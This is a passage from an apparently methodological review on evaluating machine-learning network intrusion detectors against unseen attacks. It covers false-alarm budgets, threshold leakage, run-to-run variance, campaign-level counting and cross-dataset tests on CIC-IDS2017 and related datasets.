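Jibunoh and colleagues avoid this circularity by defining a zero-day attack by its vulnerability. Whether defenders knew about a flaw does not depend on any detector, so the detection rate on such attacks could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. However, their definition does not measure how unusual the traffic is. A researcher testing flow-based detectors needs a measure that describes the flows and does not depend on the detector under test.

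The Wasserstein distance, the nearest-neighbour distance and the two-sample test meet that requirement if the researcher chooses the features and scaling first. Transfer tables need more care. If the same model produces both the table and the final score, a researcher who tests only on attacks with empty columns has picked the attacks that this model is known to miss, so the final score will almost inevitably be low. Using a different, simple model for the table reduces the problem, although two models trained on the same flows may share weaknesses.

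Measuring the held-out class beforehand is not leakage if the researcher uses the measurements only to choose which attacks to remove from training. It becomes leakage if the researcher also uses them to pick features, thresholds or model settings for the detector.

A rule fixed in advance can be simple. In the SSH example, the researcher could count a training attack as a sibling if its distance from SSH guessing is less than three times the distance between two runs of the same attack, or if a small random forest trained on it catches more than 20% of SSH guesses. Both limits are arbitrary, and another researcher might prefer stricter ones. But the researcher would then remove FTP guessing from the training data before knowing whether this would help or hurt the detector, and the detection rate on SSH guessing could still turn out high or low.

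## Scoring unseen attacks: false-alarm budget, repeated runs and baselines

After removing FTP guessing and retraining the detector, the researcher in the SSH example still has to score it on the SSH flows. The score depends first on how many false alarms the researcher allows, because almost any detector catches more attacks when it may also flag more benign traffic.

### What a 1% false-positive rate costs

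On a network with 1,000,000 benign flows a day, a detector that flags 1% of them raises 10,000 false alerts a day. If the day's traffic also includes 100 flows from a new attack and the detector catches 76% of them, it raises 76 real alerts. Only 0.75% of the 10,076 alerts then point to an attack. An analyst who spent one minute on each alert would need about 168 hours to review them all.

Better detection would hardly help, because catching all 100 attack flows would raise the share of real alerts to just 0.99%. For half of the alerts to be real at 76% detection, the detector could raise only 76 false alerts a day. That is a false-positive rate of 0.0076%, about 130 times lower than 1%.

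Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a similar case. A small site produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(intrusion | alarm) = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F]

Here p is the share of records that belong to intrusions (0.00002), D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. Because p is so small, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on F than on D. If D is 100% and F is 0.001%, about two-thirds of alarms are real. Lowering D to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising F to 0.1% reduces it to about 2%, even if D stays at 100%.

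Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of operators of power stations and similar plants suggested that most lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms are false. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argued that the field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

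A false-alarm budget of 1%, common in research, is high for a busy network. A detector that misses an attack at 1% will also miss it at any lower budget.

### Setting the threshold without the held-out attack

The researcher can fix the false-alarm budget with benign traffic alone. Zaro did so in five steps:

1. Set aside some benign flows (20,000 in this study) that the model neither trains on nor faces in the test.
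2. Train the detector without the held-out family and let it score these flows.
3. Place the threshold so that 1% of them, or 200 flows, score above it.
4. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to the held-out attack and to fresh benign flows (40,000 here).
5. Report the share of fresh benign flows that the detector flags next to the detection rate.

Steps 2 to 5 are repeated for each held-out family because each new model has its own range of scores. In the runs on known attacks, the measured false-positive rates were within 0.1 percentage points of the target.

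The number of benign flows limits how strict a budget a researcher can test. If the flows were independent, the number above a fixed threshold would vary by roughly its square root, so a count of 200 would be accurate to about 14 either way. At a budget of 0.01%, only two of the 20,000 flows would lie above the threshold, and a couple of odd connections would determine its position. At 0.001%, the rate at which two-thirds of Axelsson's alarms were real, even all 1,432,904 benign flows in the cleaned CIC-IDS2017 would leave only about 14 above the threshold, which is too few to support a claim about so strict a budget.

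Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 score on a test set containing the held-out attack is leakage, because a defender facing a new attack has no labelled examples of it to tune on. Using the held-out score to decide when to stop training or which model to publish is also leakage. A researcher who needs an unseen attack for tuning can hold out two attack families, tune on one, such as port scans, and report the final score on the other.

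### Six held-out families and four detectors

Zaro (November 2026) followed this procedure on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 after removing duplicates. Zaro grouped the attacks into six families and held out each in turn, excluding infiltration and Heartbleed because they had too few flows. The four detectors were a random forest, XGBoost, a small convolutional network and a compact Transformer. Zaro trained each detector five times per family, with a different random choice of flows and different starting values for the model each time.

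With all six families in training, the detectors caught between 99.9% and 100% of attack flows. The next table gives the average percentage they caught when a family was missing from training, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign flows.

| Held-out family | Test flows per run | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 5,000 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
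| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Port scans | 2,309 | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing (FTP and SSH) | 2,080 | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Average of the six | | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

DDoS is the only held-out family that every detector caught, and the related DoS family was still in the training data. When DoS was held out, DDoS stayed in training, yet only the tree-based models caught the DoS flows. Hulk produced roughly nine in ten of those flows, going by the counts in Engelen and colleagues' corrected release, so the DoS row mostly measures whether a model trained on one flooding tool recognises another.

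Zaro did not investigate why the two kinds of model differ here. Removing both flood families from training together would show how much the tree-based models depend on having a related family there, but Zaro did not test this. The table gives only a rough indication. Without the two flood rows, the random forest averages 64.6% and XGBoost 10.8%, about the same as the convolutional network's 12.7%. Most of XGBoost's lead over the neural networks therefore comes from one family, DoS, which had a close relative in training.

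### An AUROC of 0.949 and a detection rate of 10%

XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on held-out port scans but caught only 10% of them at the 1% false-alarm budget. This AUROC means that the average scan flow scored higher than 94.9% of benign flows, but a flow must score higher than 99% of them to trigger an alert. If 10% of the scan flows did so, the rest must have scored higher than about 94.4% of benign flows on average. On a network with a million benign flows a day, about 56,000 would score higher than a typical missed scan flow.

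Ranking detectors by AUROC alone can also favor one that catches fewer unseen attacks. Averaged over the six held-out families, XGBoost had a slightly higher AUROC than the random forest (0.966 versus 0.963) but a much lower detection rate (40.2% versus 76.2%).

AUROC is still useful as a secondary metric. A detector with a high AUROC but a low detection rate ranks the attack above most benign traffic, so better features or a second stage of filtering might make it usable.

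### Five runs that disagree

The Transformer's 17.6% on the held-out botnet is the average of one run at 88.2% and four runs at 0.0%. The random forest caught between 80.8% and 85.1% of port scans in two runs and between 22.9% and 25.9% in the other three, so no run was close to its 48.1% average. Depending on the run, someone who trained the Transformer only once could have honestly reported that it detects unseen botnets or that it misses them.

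Zaro attributes such swings to the random sampling of training flows. A new attack family may lie close to a model's boundary between benign and hostile traffic, and because the flows of one attack are so alike, a small shift in the boundary puts nearly all of them on the other side.

An average with a margin of error hides this pattern. The 95% confidence interval for the Transformer's botnet result is 17.6% plus or minus 49 points, which extends below zero. Listing all five values takes little more space and shows that the outcome was all or nothing.

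More runs reduce the uncertainty from sampling and training, but they add no new attacks because every run draws on the same week of recorded data.

### One set of results, three averages

XGBoost's unweighted average over the six families is 40.2%. Weighting each family by its number of test flows raises the average to 70.0%, because DoS and DDoS make up 10,000 of the 14,642 test flows and XGBoost detected nearly all of both. That weighting depends on an arbitrary cap of 5,000 test flows per family. Weighting by the number of flows in the whole cleaned dataset gives about 94%.

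| Detector | Each family counts equally | Weighted by test flows | Weighted by all flows in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2% | 85.1% | 97% |
| XGBoost | 40.2% | 70.0% | 94% |
| Convolutional network | 25.8% | 37.0% | 37% |
| Transformer | 22.8% | 37.1% | 36% |

Zaro reports the first two columns, and the last is calculated from the per-family rates and the published family sizes. Weighting by flows gives the share of all hostile connections that the detector would flag, which few defenders ask about. A flooding tool makes thousands of connections in a few minutes, while a web attack that steals a customer database may need only a handful, so flooding attacks can dominate the average. Counting families equally avoids this problem but gives the 32 web-attack flows as much influence as 5,000 DoS flows. A paper that reports only one average should at least state how it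 weighted the families.

### Altered attacks as a substitute for new ones

Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as simulated zero-day attacks, and to use the held-out families only to check that the altered flows behaved like new attacks. The altered flows did not, and this mismatch became the subject of the paper.

The methods for altering flows ranged from random changes to searches that adjusted one feature at a time and kept every change that made the flow look less like an attack to the detector. The table gives the lowest detection rate across these methods, first for changes that at most roughly double a typical feature, then for a stress test that changes a typical feature about fivefold.

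| Detector | Moderate changes | Stress test | Held-out families (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

Testing on moderately altered flows overstates detection of unseen families by 24 to 72 points. It also ranks the two neural networks in the wrong order, because the Transformer resisted alteration better than the convolutional network but caught slightly less of the held-out families. The two rankings match only in placing the tree-based models above the neural ones, and with four detectors the rank correlation of 0.60 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

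The tree-based models might have scored high only because the search for evasions was weak, so Zaro also used an exact solver to look for any permitted change that would get a flow past them. At the moderate size, the solver proved that no such change existed for at least 99.8% of the flows tested against the random forest and for every flow tested against XGBoost. The models do resist these changes, but this result covers attacks they had already trained on.

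Most altered flows were also internally inconsistent, for example with a byte rate that did not match the bytes and duration. Enforcing consistency left the gap almost unchanged. Zaro acknowledges that the experiment is still limited because a flow with consistent numbers may not be one that a real sequence of packets could produce.

### Detectors that train only on benign traffic

A poor held-out score may mean that the detector depends too much on familiar attacks, or that the new attack hardly stands out in flow records. Running a detector trained only on benign traffic at the same false-alarm budget helps to tell which. Zaro did this with an isolation forest and an autoencoder. Their detection rates are shown below beside those of the random forest trained on the other five families.

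| Attack family | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | Random forest, family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 0.3% | 4.7% | 98.8% |
| DDoS | 0.0% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Port scans | 61.0% | 17.9% | 48.1% |
| Password guessing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| Botnet | 1.7% | 4.5% | 94.0% |
| Web attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | 10.5% | 4.6% | 76.2% |

At this budget, a benign-only detector flags an attack flow only if it scores it as more unusual than 99% of benign flows. The autoencoder's AUROC on DDoS was 0.959, so on average a DDoS flow scored higher than about 96% of benign flows, but the detector caught only 0.6% of DDoS flows. Hindy and colleagues reported 99.67% on DDoS with an autoencoder, but they allowed it to flag about 19% of benign flows. The two results differ mainly because of the thresholds, although the dataset versions, features and networks also differ.

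The isolation forest beat the random forest only on port scans. Running both might catch more attacks, but if each flags 1% of benign flows, together they can flag up to 2%. A fair comparison would therefore have to divide the false-alarm budget between them.

Zaro tried a third approach, training the tree-based models to name the attack family and raising an alert whenever the model was not confident that a flow was benign. The average rate on held-out families fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the random forest and rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from the botnet, where its rate rose from 20.6% to 89.9%. That botnet was recorded during a single hour, so the gain is weak evidence for the method.

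### The same test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018

The second dataset was too large for the available memory, so Zaro drew a random sample of about 1.4 million flows and trained three of the detectors three times each.

| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 99.9% | 99.3% | 6.0% |
| DDoS | 100% | 94.3% | 40.6% |
| Port scans | 44.5% | 17.9% | 11.2% |
| Password guessing | 100% | 100% | 7.3% |
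| Botnet | 100% | 99.9% | 67.0% |
| Web attacks | 55.7% | 14.5% | 38.8% |
| Average | 83.3% | 71.0% | 28.5% |

The tree-based models again detected port scans and web attacks poorly, and the convolutional network again missed most DoS flows. But XGBoost detected every password-guessing flow here, compared with 4.2% in the 2017 data, so an attack family that seems hard to detect in one recording can be easy to detect in another. The study does not explain the difference.

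Testing on altered attacks overstated detection here too, by 17 to 68 points. Although Zaro describes this dataset as independently captured, the same institute made both datasets with many of the same tools, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with an unrelated network would be. The study is also limited by the modest size of its neural networks and the lack of a split that keeps whole sessions together. No detector was trained in a way meant to improve its performance on unfamiliar attacks.

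### Zoppi and colleagues: 47 algorithms on 11 datasets

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about benign-only and related methods. They tested 47 algorithms on 11 public datasets, including NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and both CIC collections. For each attack category in each dataset, they made a version of the training data without that category, which gave 58 versions in addition to the 11 complete ones.

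Zoppi and colleagues' unsupervised algorithms train without labels and flag unusual records. The most successful was FastABOD, which measures the angles between a record and pairs of its neighbours. These angles vary little for a record far from the others, because the others all lie in roughly the same direction from it. They also tried boosting, which combines many quickly trained copies of an algorithm.

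| Algorithm | Uses attack labels | Unknown attacks detected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Yes | 38% | 94.8% |
| Random forest | Yes | 35% | 94.5% |
| AutoGluon (deep learning) | Yes | 36% | 90.1% |
| Isolation forest | No | 55% | 87.6% |
| FastABOD | No | 64% | 85.3% |
| FastABOD with boosting | No | 65% | 90.8% |

On average, every supervised algorithm detected at most 40% of the unknown attacks, while every unsupervised one detected at least 50%. In Zaro's study, by contrast, the supervised random forest caught 76.2% and the unsupervised isolation forest caught 10.5%.

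The false-alarm budget probably accounts for part of the difference. Zoppi and colleagues set no common false-positive rate. They kept the settings that gave each algorithm the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that combines correct verdicts, missed attacks and false alarms, with 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. The settings that maximise it depend on the share of attacks in the traffic, which is 32% of records in their average dataset and 80% in their version of CIC-IDS2017. With so many attacks, a false-positive rate of a few percent lowers the score only slightly. The paper gives no false-positive rates, but notes that unsupervised methods tend to raise more false alarms, so those methods may have had a looser threshold than the supervised ones.

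The tuning may also have helped them. Zoppi and colleagues split each dataset equally into training and test data and describe no separate validation set. For each version of the data, they compared the best supervised algorithm with the best unsupervised one, choosing both by their scores on the test set, which contained the unknown attacks.

Their rule was that unsupervised methods with boosting become the better choice overall once unknown attacks exceed about 10% of the test data. On a network with a million flows a day, that would be 100,000 flows from unknown attacks, which hardly any organisation faces.

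Xu and Liu (2025) report enough detail in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* to show how much thresholds matter. They held Slowloris, Slowhttptest and the botnet out of the original CIC-IDS2017 and tested on 13,261 flows from these attacks and an equal number of benign flows. Two of their detectors were neural networks trained on the remaining attacks. The other two were trained only on benign traffic: a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the benign flows, and local outlier factor, which flags flows in sparsely populated regions.

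| Detector | Trained on attacks | Unseen attack flows caught | Benign flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | Yes | 17.5% | 0.2% |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 19.5% | 1.9% |
| One-class support vector machine | No | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Local outlier factor | No | 38.0% | 16.3% |

The one-class machine caught nearly four times as many attack flows as the simple network, but it also flagged about 27 times as many benign ones. Its precision was 91% on this test set, which was evenly split between attack and benign flows, but with a million benign flows and 100 attack flows a day, about one in a thousand of its alerts would be real. These figures don't show which detector would catch more attacks at an equal number of false alarms.

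The paper reports a recall of 83.7% for local outlier factor, but that figure is the share of benign flows the detector let through. Its recall on attacks is 38.0%, based on the paper's own counts of correct and incorrect classifications.

The choice of held-out attacks also favoured the one-class machine. Every attack class in the dataset was new to it, and Xu and Liu list its detection rate on each. It caught 94.8% of Slowhttptest but 4.4% of the botnet, 1.0% of port scans and 0.1% of SSH guessing. If Xu and Liu had held out port scans, FTP guessing and SSH guessing instead, it would have scored about 1%.

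Thresholds do not explain all the differences between detectors. In the *Jev-IDS* experiment on NSL-KDD, an isolation forest caught 57% of new attack flows and a random forest 26%, with about the same number of false alarms. In Zaro's data, the tree-based models had a higher AUROC on held-out families than the isolation forest, about 0.96 against 0.88, so they did better across thresholds overall. Which approach does better seems to depend on whether the new attack resembles the old ones more than it differs from benign traffic, and that varies between datasets. Zoppi and colleagues averaged over 11 datasets, uncorrected as far as the paper indicates, and searched many more settings, while Zaro used two corrected datasets and one configuration of each detector.

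*Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in models that identify the type of internet traffic. The best method for detecting unfamiliar traffic changed with the share of flows it was allowed to reject. A ranking of methods for unseen attacks therefore needs a stated budget, and preferably a second one to check whether the order holds.

### Campaigns as the unit of evidence

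Because flows from one campaign are often near-copies, a detector tends to catch nearly all of them or nearly none, as the Transformer did with the botnet. Statisticians who sample people in clusters, such as pupils within schools, use a formula that also fits this case:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of flows, m is the number per campaign, and ρ measures how strongly verdicts within a campaign agree, from 0 for unrelated verdicts to 1 for identical ones. For 32 flows from one campaign and a ρ of 0.9, the result is 32 / 28.9, or about 1.1, so the 32 flows count as about one independent observation. A thousand flows from the same campaign would also give about 1.1.

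The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's timetable for CIC-IDS2017 shows how few campaigns lie behind the six families.

| Family | Test flows per run in Zaro's study | What the testers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| DoS | 5,000 | Four tools, once each, in one morning |
| DDoS | 5,000 | One attack of 20 minutes |
| Port scans | 2,309 | 27 short scans by one machine against one server in one afternoon |
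| Password guessing | 2,080 | One hour against FTP and one against SSH |
| Botnet | 221 | One hour, with five infected machines |
| Web attacks | 32 | Three attacks in one morning |

Zaro draws no conclusions about the botnet and web-attack families because they have few flows. The DDoS results deserve the same caution despite their 5,000 test flows, because all of those flows come from a single attack.

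The random forest caught 57.3% of password guessing when that family was held out, with a margin of 2.2 points over the five runs. That margin may understate the uncertainty about how well the forest detects guessing. Engelen and colleagues' corrected release contains 3,973 FTP guessing flows and 2,980 SSH ones, so FTP makes up 57% of the family, and the forest may have caught almost every FTP guess and almost no SSH guess. The version that named attack families also scored 57.3%, which is consistent with this explanation. The paper has no breakdown by service, so the explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, the forest detected one of two campaigns, and the 95% confidence interval for one out of two is about 1% to 99%.

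To claim with 95% confidence that a detector catches more than 90% of new campaigns, a researcher would need to test it on 29 independent campaigns and have it detect all of them. A detector with a true rate of 90% would do that slightly less than 5% of the time. No attack family in CIC-IDS2017 has nearly that many campaigns.

Counting by campaign can also work in a detector's favour. An operator doesn't need an alert for every connection of a port scan. If a scan makes 1,000 connections within a few minutes and the detector flags 10% of them, 100 alerts from one machine would stand out, even among 10,000 false alerts spread across the network over a day. But the researcher must define in advance what counts as catching a campaign, and a single alert is not enough. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 1,000 flows that the detector could not tell from benign traffic would produce about ten alerts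 by chance. A sensible rule might require the detector to flag at least half of a campaign's flows, or several times as many as expected by chance.

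## Testing on another network

Even 29 independent password-guessing campaigns would share the same machines, simulated users and recording program if they all came from one test network. To avoid this overlap, a researcher can run a cross-dataset test, which means training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another recorded in a different network. A detector that relied on testbed artefacts, such as the default settings of the attack machine, should fail this test.

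Some papers use the term "cross-dataset" for a weaker test. *From Detection to Response* (2026) has a section headed "Cross-Dataset Generalization" that compares 99.84% accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 95.30% on UNSW-NB15. But it rebalanced the training data for each dataset, so it evidently trained a separate model on each. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026) appears to do the same with CIC-IDS2017 (98.7%) and NSL-KDD (98.2%). Such scores show that a method works on two benchmarks, but not that a model trained on one network works on another.

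### How to run the test

The two datasets need the same features, which can be difficult to arrange. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, treat a flow record as the result of what the two machines did, the characteristics of the network around them, and the settings of the program that wrote the record. One network may run SSH on port 22 and another on port 4022, and one program may give durations in seconds and another in milliseconds. A model can learn any of these differences.

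The test then runs as follows:

1. Convert both datasets to the same features. If both come with their recorded packets, run one flow program over both. Otherwise keep only the features that both contain, and check the units.
2. Match the labels. Assign each dataset's attack names to shared families, and score any class without a counterpart separately.
3. Train on the first dataset with the shared features only. Score the model on other campaigns from that dataset as a baseline.
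4. Set the alert threshold on benign flows from the first dataset.
5. Apply the model and threshold, unchanged, to the second dataset. Report the detection rate for each family and the false-positive rate.
6. Swap the datasets and repeat.

Step 1 needs particular care when a dataset lacks a feature. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, used TCP flags as features, but one of their test datasets did not record them. They entered zeros instead, so a model cannot distinguish a packet whose flags were not recorded from one with no flags set.

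In the SSH example, the researcher could train on CIC-IDS2017 without any password guessing and test on the SSH guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attackers used Patator in both datasets, but the servers, users and attack machines would be new.

### Between CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018

Campos trained three models on each dataset and tested them on the other, using the features and labels that the two datasets share. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published detection rates and balanced accuracies.

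| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 68% | 11% | 0.776 |
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 37% | 7% | 0.517 |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 24% | 0.1% | 0.381 |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 40% | 8% | 0.459 |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 63% | 32% | 0.430 |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 30% | 21% | 0.274 |

The random forest has the highest F1 score in both directions, but an operator might prefer the XGBoost model trained on the 2017 data. It caught a third as many attack flows as the forest but raised about a hundredth as many false alarms.

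The forest's two F1 scores, 0.776 and 0.459, are not directly comparable, because F1 rises with the share of attacks in the test set. Campos cut the benign flows in the 2018 data from about 13.5 million to 2 million, so attacks made up 58% of that test set, compared with 20% of the 2017 test set. With all the benign flows, the same detection and false-positive rates would give an F1 of about 0.62 instead of 0.776. If the 2017 test set had also held 58% attacks, the score of 0.459 would have been about 0.55. Roughly 0.09 of the 0.32 gap between the two directions therefore comes from the mix of flows.

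Campos calls the drop in performance sharp, and it is when compared with the 0.997 from a random split, but campaign splits give a fairer comparison. A random forest trained and tested on separate campaigns within the 2018 data reached an F1 of at most 0.767. The forest trained on the 2017 network scored 0.776 on the same data, so changing networks did not lower its score. When the forest was trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, its F1 fell from 0.519 to 0.459. XGBoost's F1 fell much further, from 0.580 to 0.381 on the 2018 data and from 0.596 to 0.274 on the 2017 data. Much of the forest's apparent failure to transfer is therefore the ordinary difficulty of recognising a new campaign in faulty data.

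Campos left out the corrected 2018 data because of its size, so these results come from the original releases. Correcting the 2017 data greatly improved the campaign-split scores, so a corrected cross-dataset test could give quite different results.

When Campos's models had to name the type of attack, XGBoost scored an F1 of 0.813 on the 2017 data, much higher than the 0.274 in the table. But the 0.813 is apparently an average that weights each class by its size, and about 80% of the flows are benign. The model's balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, was 0.286.

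### Between less similar networks

Two other studies from 2026 found much steeper drops. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) report that a random forest trained and tested on the same dataset reached 95.08% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on ToN-IoT. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, its accuracy was 38.07% on ToN-IoT and 39.54% on UNSW-NB15.

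The published figures imply that the forest trained on UNSW-NB15 flagged 38% of the attack flows in ToN-IoT and about 62% of the benign ones. The forest trained on ToN-IoT flagged 53% of the attack flows in UNSW-NB15 and about 84% of the benign ones. Both did worse than random guessing, evidently because some pattern that marked attacks in one dataset marked benign traffic in the other.

Hakim and colleagues trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset, which contains traffic from a testbed of industrial devices. They tested the models on Gotham 2025, which has 104 devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed. All four had an F1 of about 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset, but when the test traffic had a natural share of attacks, their F1 was only 0.18–0.28 on Gotham and 0.09–0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT.

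Hakim and colleagues replaced port numbers with four broad categories to prevent one known shortcut, but the models relied on the categories instead. The decision tree's most important feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT.

Earlier studies had found similar losses. Magán-Carrión, Urda and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Reliability of Network Intrusion Detection Systems through Dataset Integration*, used UNSW-NB15, NSL-KDD and UGR'16, which contains traffic from a Spanish internet provider. The datasets shared too few features, so the researchers turned batches of flows into counts. Average AUROC fell from 0.905 within a dataset to 0.533 across datasets. According to Hakim and colleagues, Cantone and colleagues (2024) trained four classifiers on one office-type network and tested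 them on three other datasets, where accuracy fell from near-perfect to chance. Cantone and colleagues blamed anomalies in the individual datasets.

Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained seven models on each of the NetFlow versions of UNSW-NB15, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT and tested them on the others. The F1 scores of the four supervised models fell by 56 percentage points on average, from about 88% to 32%. Those of the three models trained only on benign traffic fell by 28 points, from about 70% to 42%.

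Layeghy and Portmann conclude that models trained only on benign traffic generalise better. But they tested these models on sets with equal numbers of attack and benign flows, where a program that flagged every flow as an attack would get an F1 score of 67%. The benign-only models scored barely above that before they were tested on another network, so their scores had less room to fall.

Training only on benign traffic does not solve the problem either. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*, trained four detectors on 50,000 benign flows from CIC-IDS2017 and four on 50,000 from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The table gives their AUROC.

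| Detector | Within 2017 | Within 2018 | 2017 to 2018 | 2018 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.937 | 0.849 | 0.666 | 0.634 |
| Isolation forest | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.643 | 0.588 |
| Autoencoder | 0.978 | 0.920 | 0.643 | 0.575 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.641 | 0.774 |

The autoencoder was the best detector when trained and tested on the 2017 data but the worst when trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, so the ranking within one dataset did not predict the ranking across two.

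### Comparing a score with flagging everything

Some scores in these studies look respectable, or differ widely when the training and test datasets are swapped, mainly because of the share of attacks in the test set. If that share is p, a program that flags every flow as an attack has an accuracy of p and an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). The table compares some reported results with this program's scores, using attack shares taken or calculated from the papers.

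| Study | Test | Reported score | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain, Khan and colleagues | Logistic regression, UNSW-NB15 to ToN-IoT | 77.8% accuracy | 77.9% |
| Verkerken and colleagues | One-class machine, 2018 to 2017 | F1 0.848 | 0.848 |
| Layeghy and Portmann | Extra-Trees, UNSW-NB15 to BoT-IoT | F1 94.8% | 99.8% |
| Layeghy and Portmann | Extra-Trees, BoT-IoT to UNSW-NB15 | F1 4.9% | 7.7% |
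| Hakim and colleagues | Decision tree, Edge-IIoTset to WUSTL-IIoT | F1 0.134 | 0.136 |

None of these five detectors did better than the program that flags everything. Layeghy and Portmann present the result for Extra-Trees, a relative of the random forest, as their clearest case of asymmetry, with good transfer in one direction and almost none in the other. But more than 99% of BoT-IoT flows are attacks, compared with 4% in UNSW-NB15, so the program shows the same asymmetry.

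The share of attacks in a test set can also change which network looks harder. Hakim and colleagues found that WUSTL-IIoT was easier than Gotham in their "balanced" tests but harder when attacks kept their natural share. Their published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the "balanced" sets still had different shares of attacks, about 10% for Gotham and about 37% for WUSTL-IIoT. Detection and false-positive rates avoid this problem because neither depends on the share of attacks.

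### Detectors that did transfer

Apruzzese and colleagues found several detectors that recognised attacks from other networks. They used benign traffic from the same network for training and testing, and changed only the attacks. In each network they trained one random forest per attack type. The forests from ToN-IoT, which has no botnet class, had an average F1 of 82% on botnet traffic from other datasets, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of benign flows. Forests trained on a collection of distributed denial-of-service attacks reached 99.5% on denial of service across three datasets, including their own.

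The botnet result is encouraging but probably too high. For each unfamiliar attack, Apruzzese and colleagues tried every forest on a labelled sample of that attack, then reported the best one's score on the remaining flows. A defender facing a new botnet has no such sample. The botnet traffic may not have been entirely new either. UNSW-NB15 has no class called botnet, so the two classes they count as botnets are presumably backdoors and worms, and ToN-IoT also has a backdoor class.

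Mixing networks also creates an artefact. If the benign flows come from network A and the attacks from network B, anything that differs between the networks also separates benign flows from attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues faced this problem when they trained detectors on one network's benign traffic and other networks' attacks. Nearly all the F1 scores were above 99%, even for UNSW-NB15, where detectors trained on the network's own botnet traffic had reached only 83%. They warn that results this high need investigation. They compared the features that four detectors of one botnet relied on and found that these mostly differed, so they could not rule out leftover effects of the network.

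Some detectors transfer without this complication. For example, D'hooge and colleagues' models for detecting password guessing and denial of service lost little performance when trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested on CIC-IDS2017. These were familiar attacks, though, and the datasets are related.

### Finding the cause of a drop

A detector trained on one network may miss a held-out attack on another for reasons other than the attack's novelty. The benign traffic may be different, the flow program may have computed the features differently, or some labels may be wrong.

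The researcher should first test the detector on the second network with an attack family it learned on the first. If it cannot recognise that family there, its failure on an unseen attack is weak evidence that novelty is the cause. The SSH example therefore needs four detection rates, all at the same false-positive rate. The numbers here are invented.

| Password guessing in training? | SSH guessing in CIC-IDS2017 | SSH guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
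|---|---|---|
| Yes | 99% | 90% |
| No | 60% | 20% |

When the detector is trained on password guessing, changing the network lowers its score by 9 points, so it can still recognise the attack in the 2018 traffic. Most of the 70-point gap between 90% and 20% is therefore due to leaving password guessing out of training. If the top right figure had been 25% instead of 90%, we could have learned almost nothing from the 20% below it.

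By this standard, D'hooge and colleagues' results suggest that the pair suits a held-out test on password guessing, at least when the detector is trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data. The results do not support using the pair to test on web attacks or infiltration, where transfer failed.

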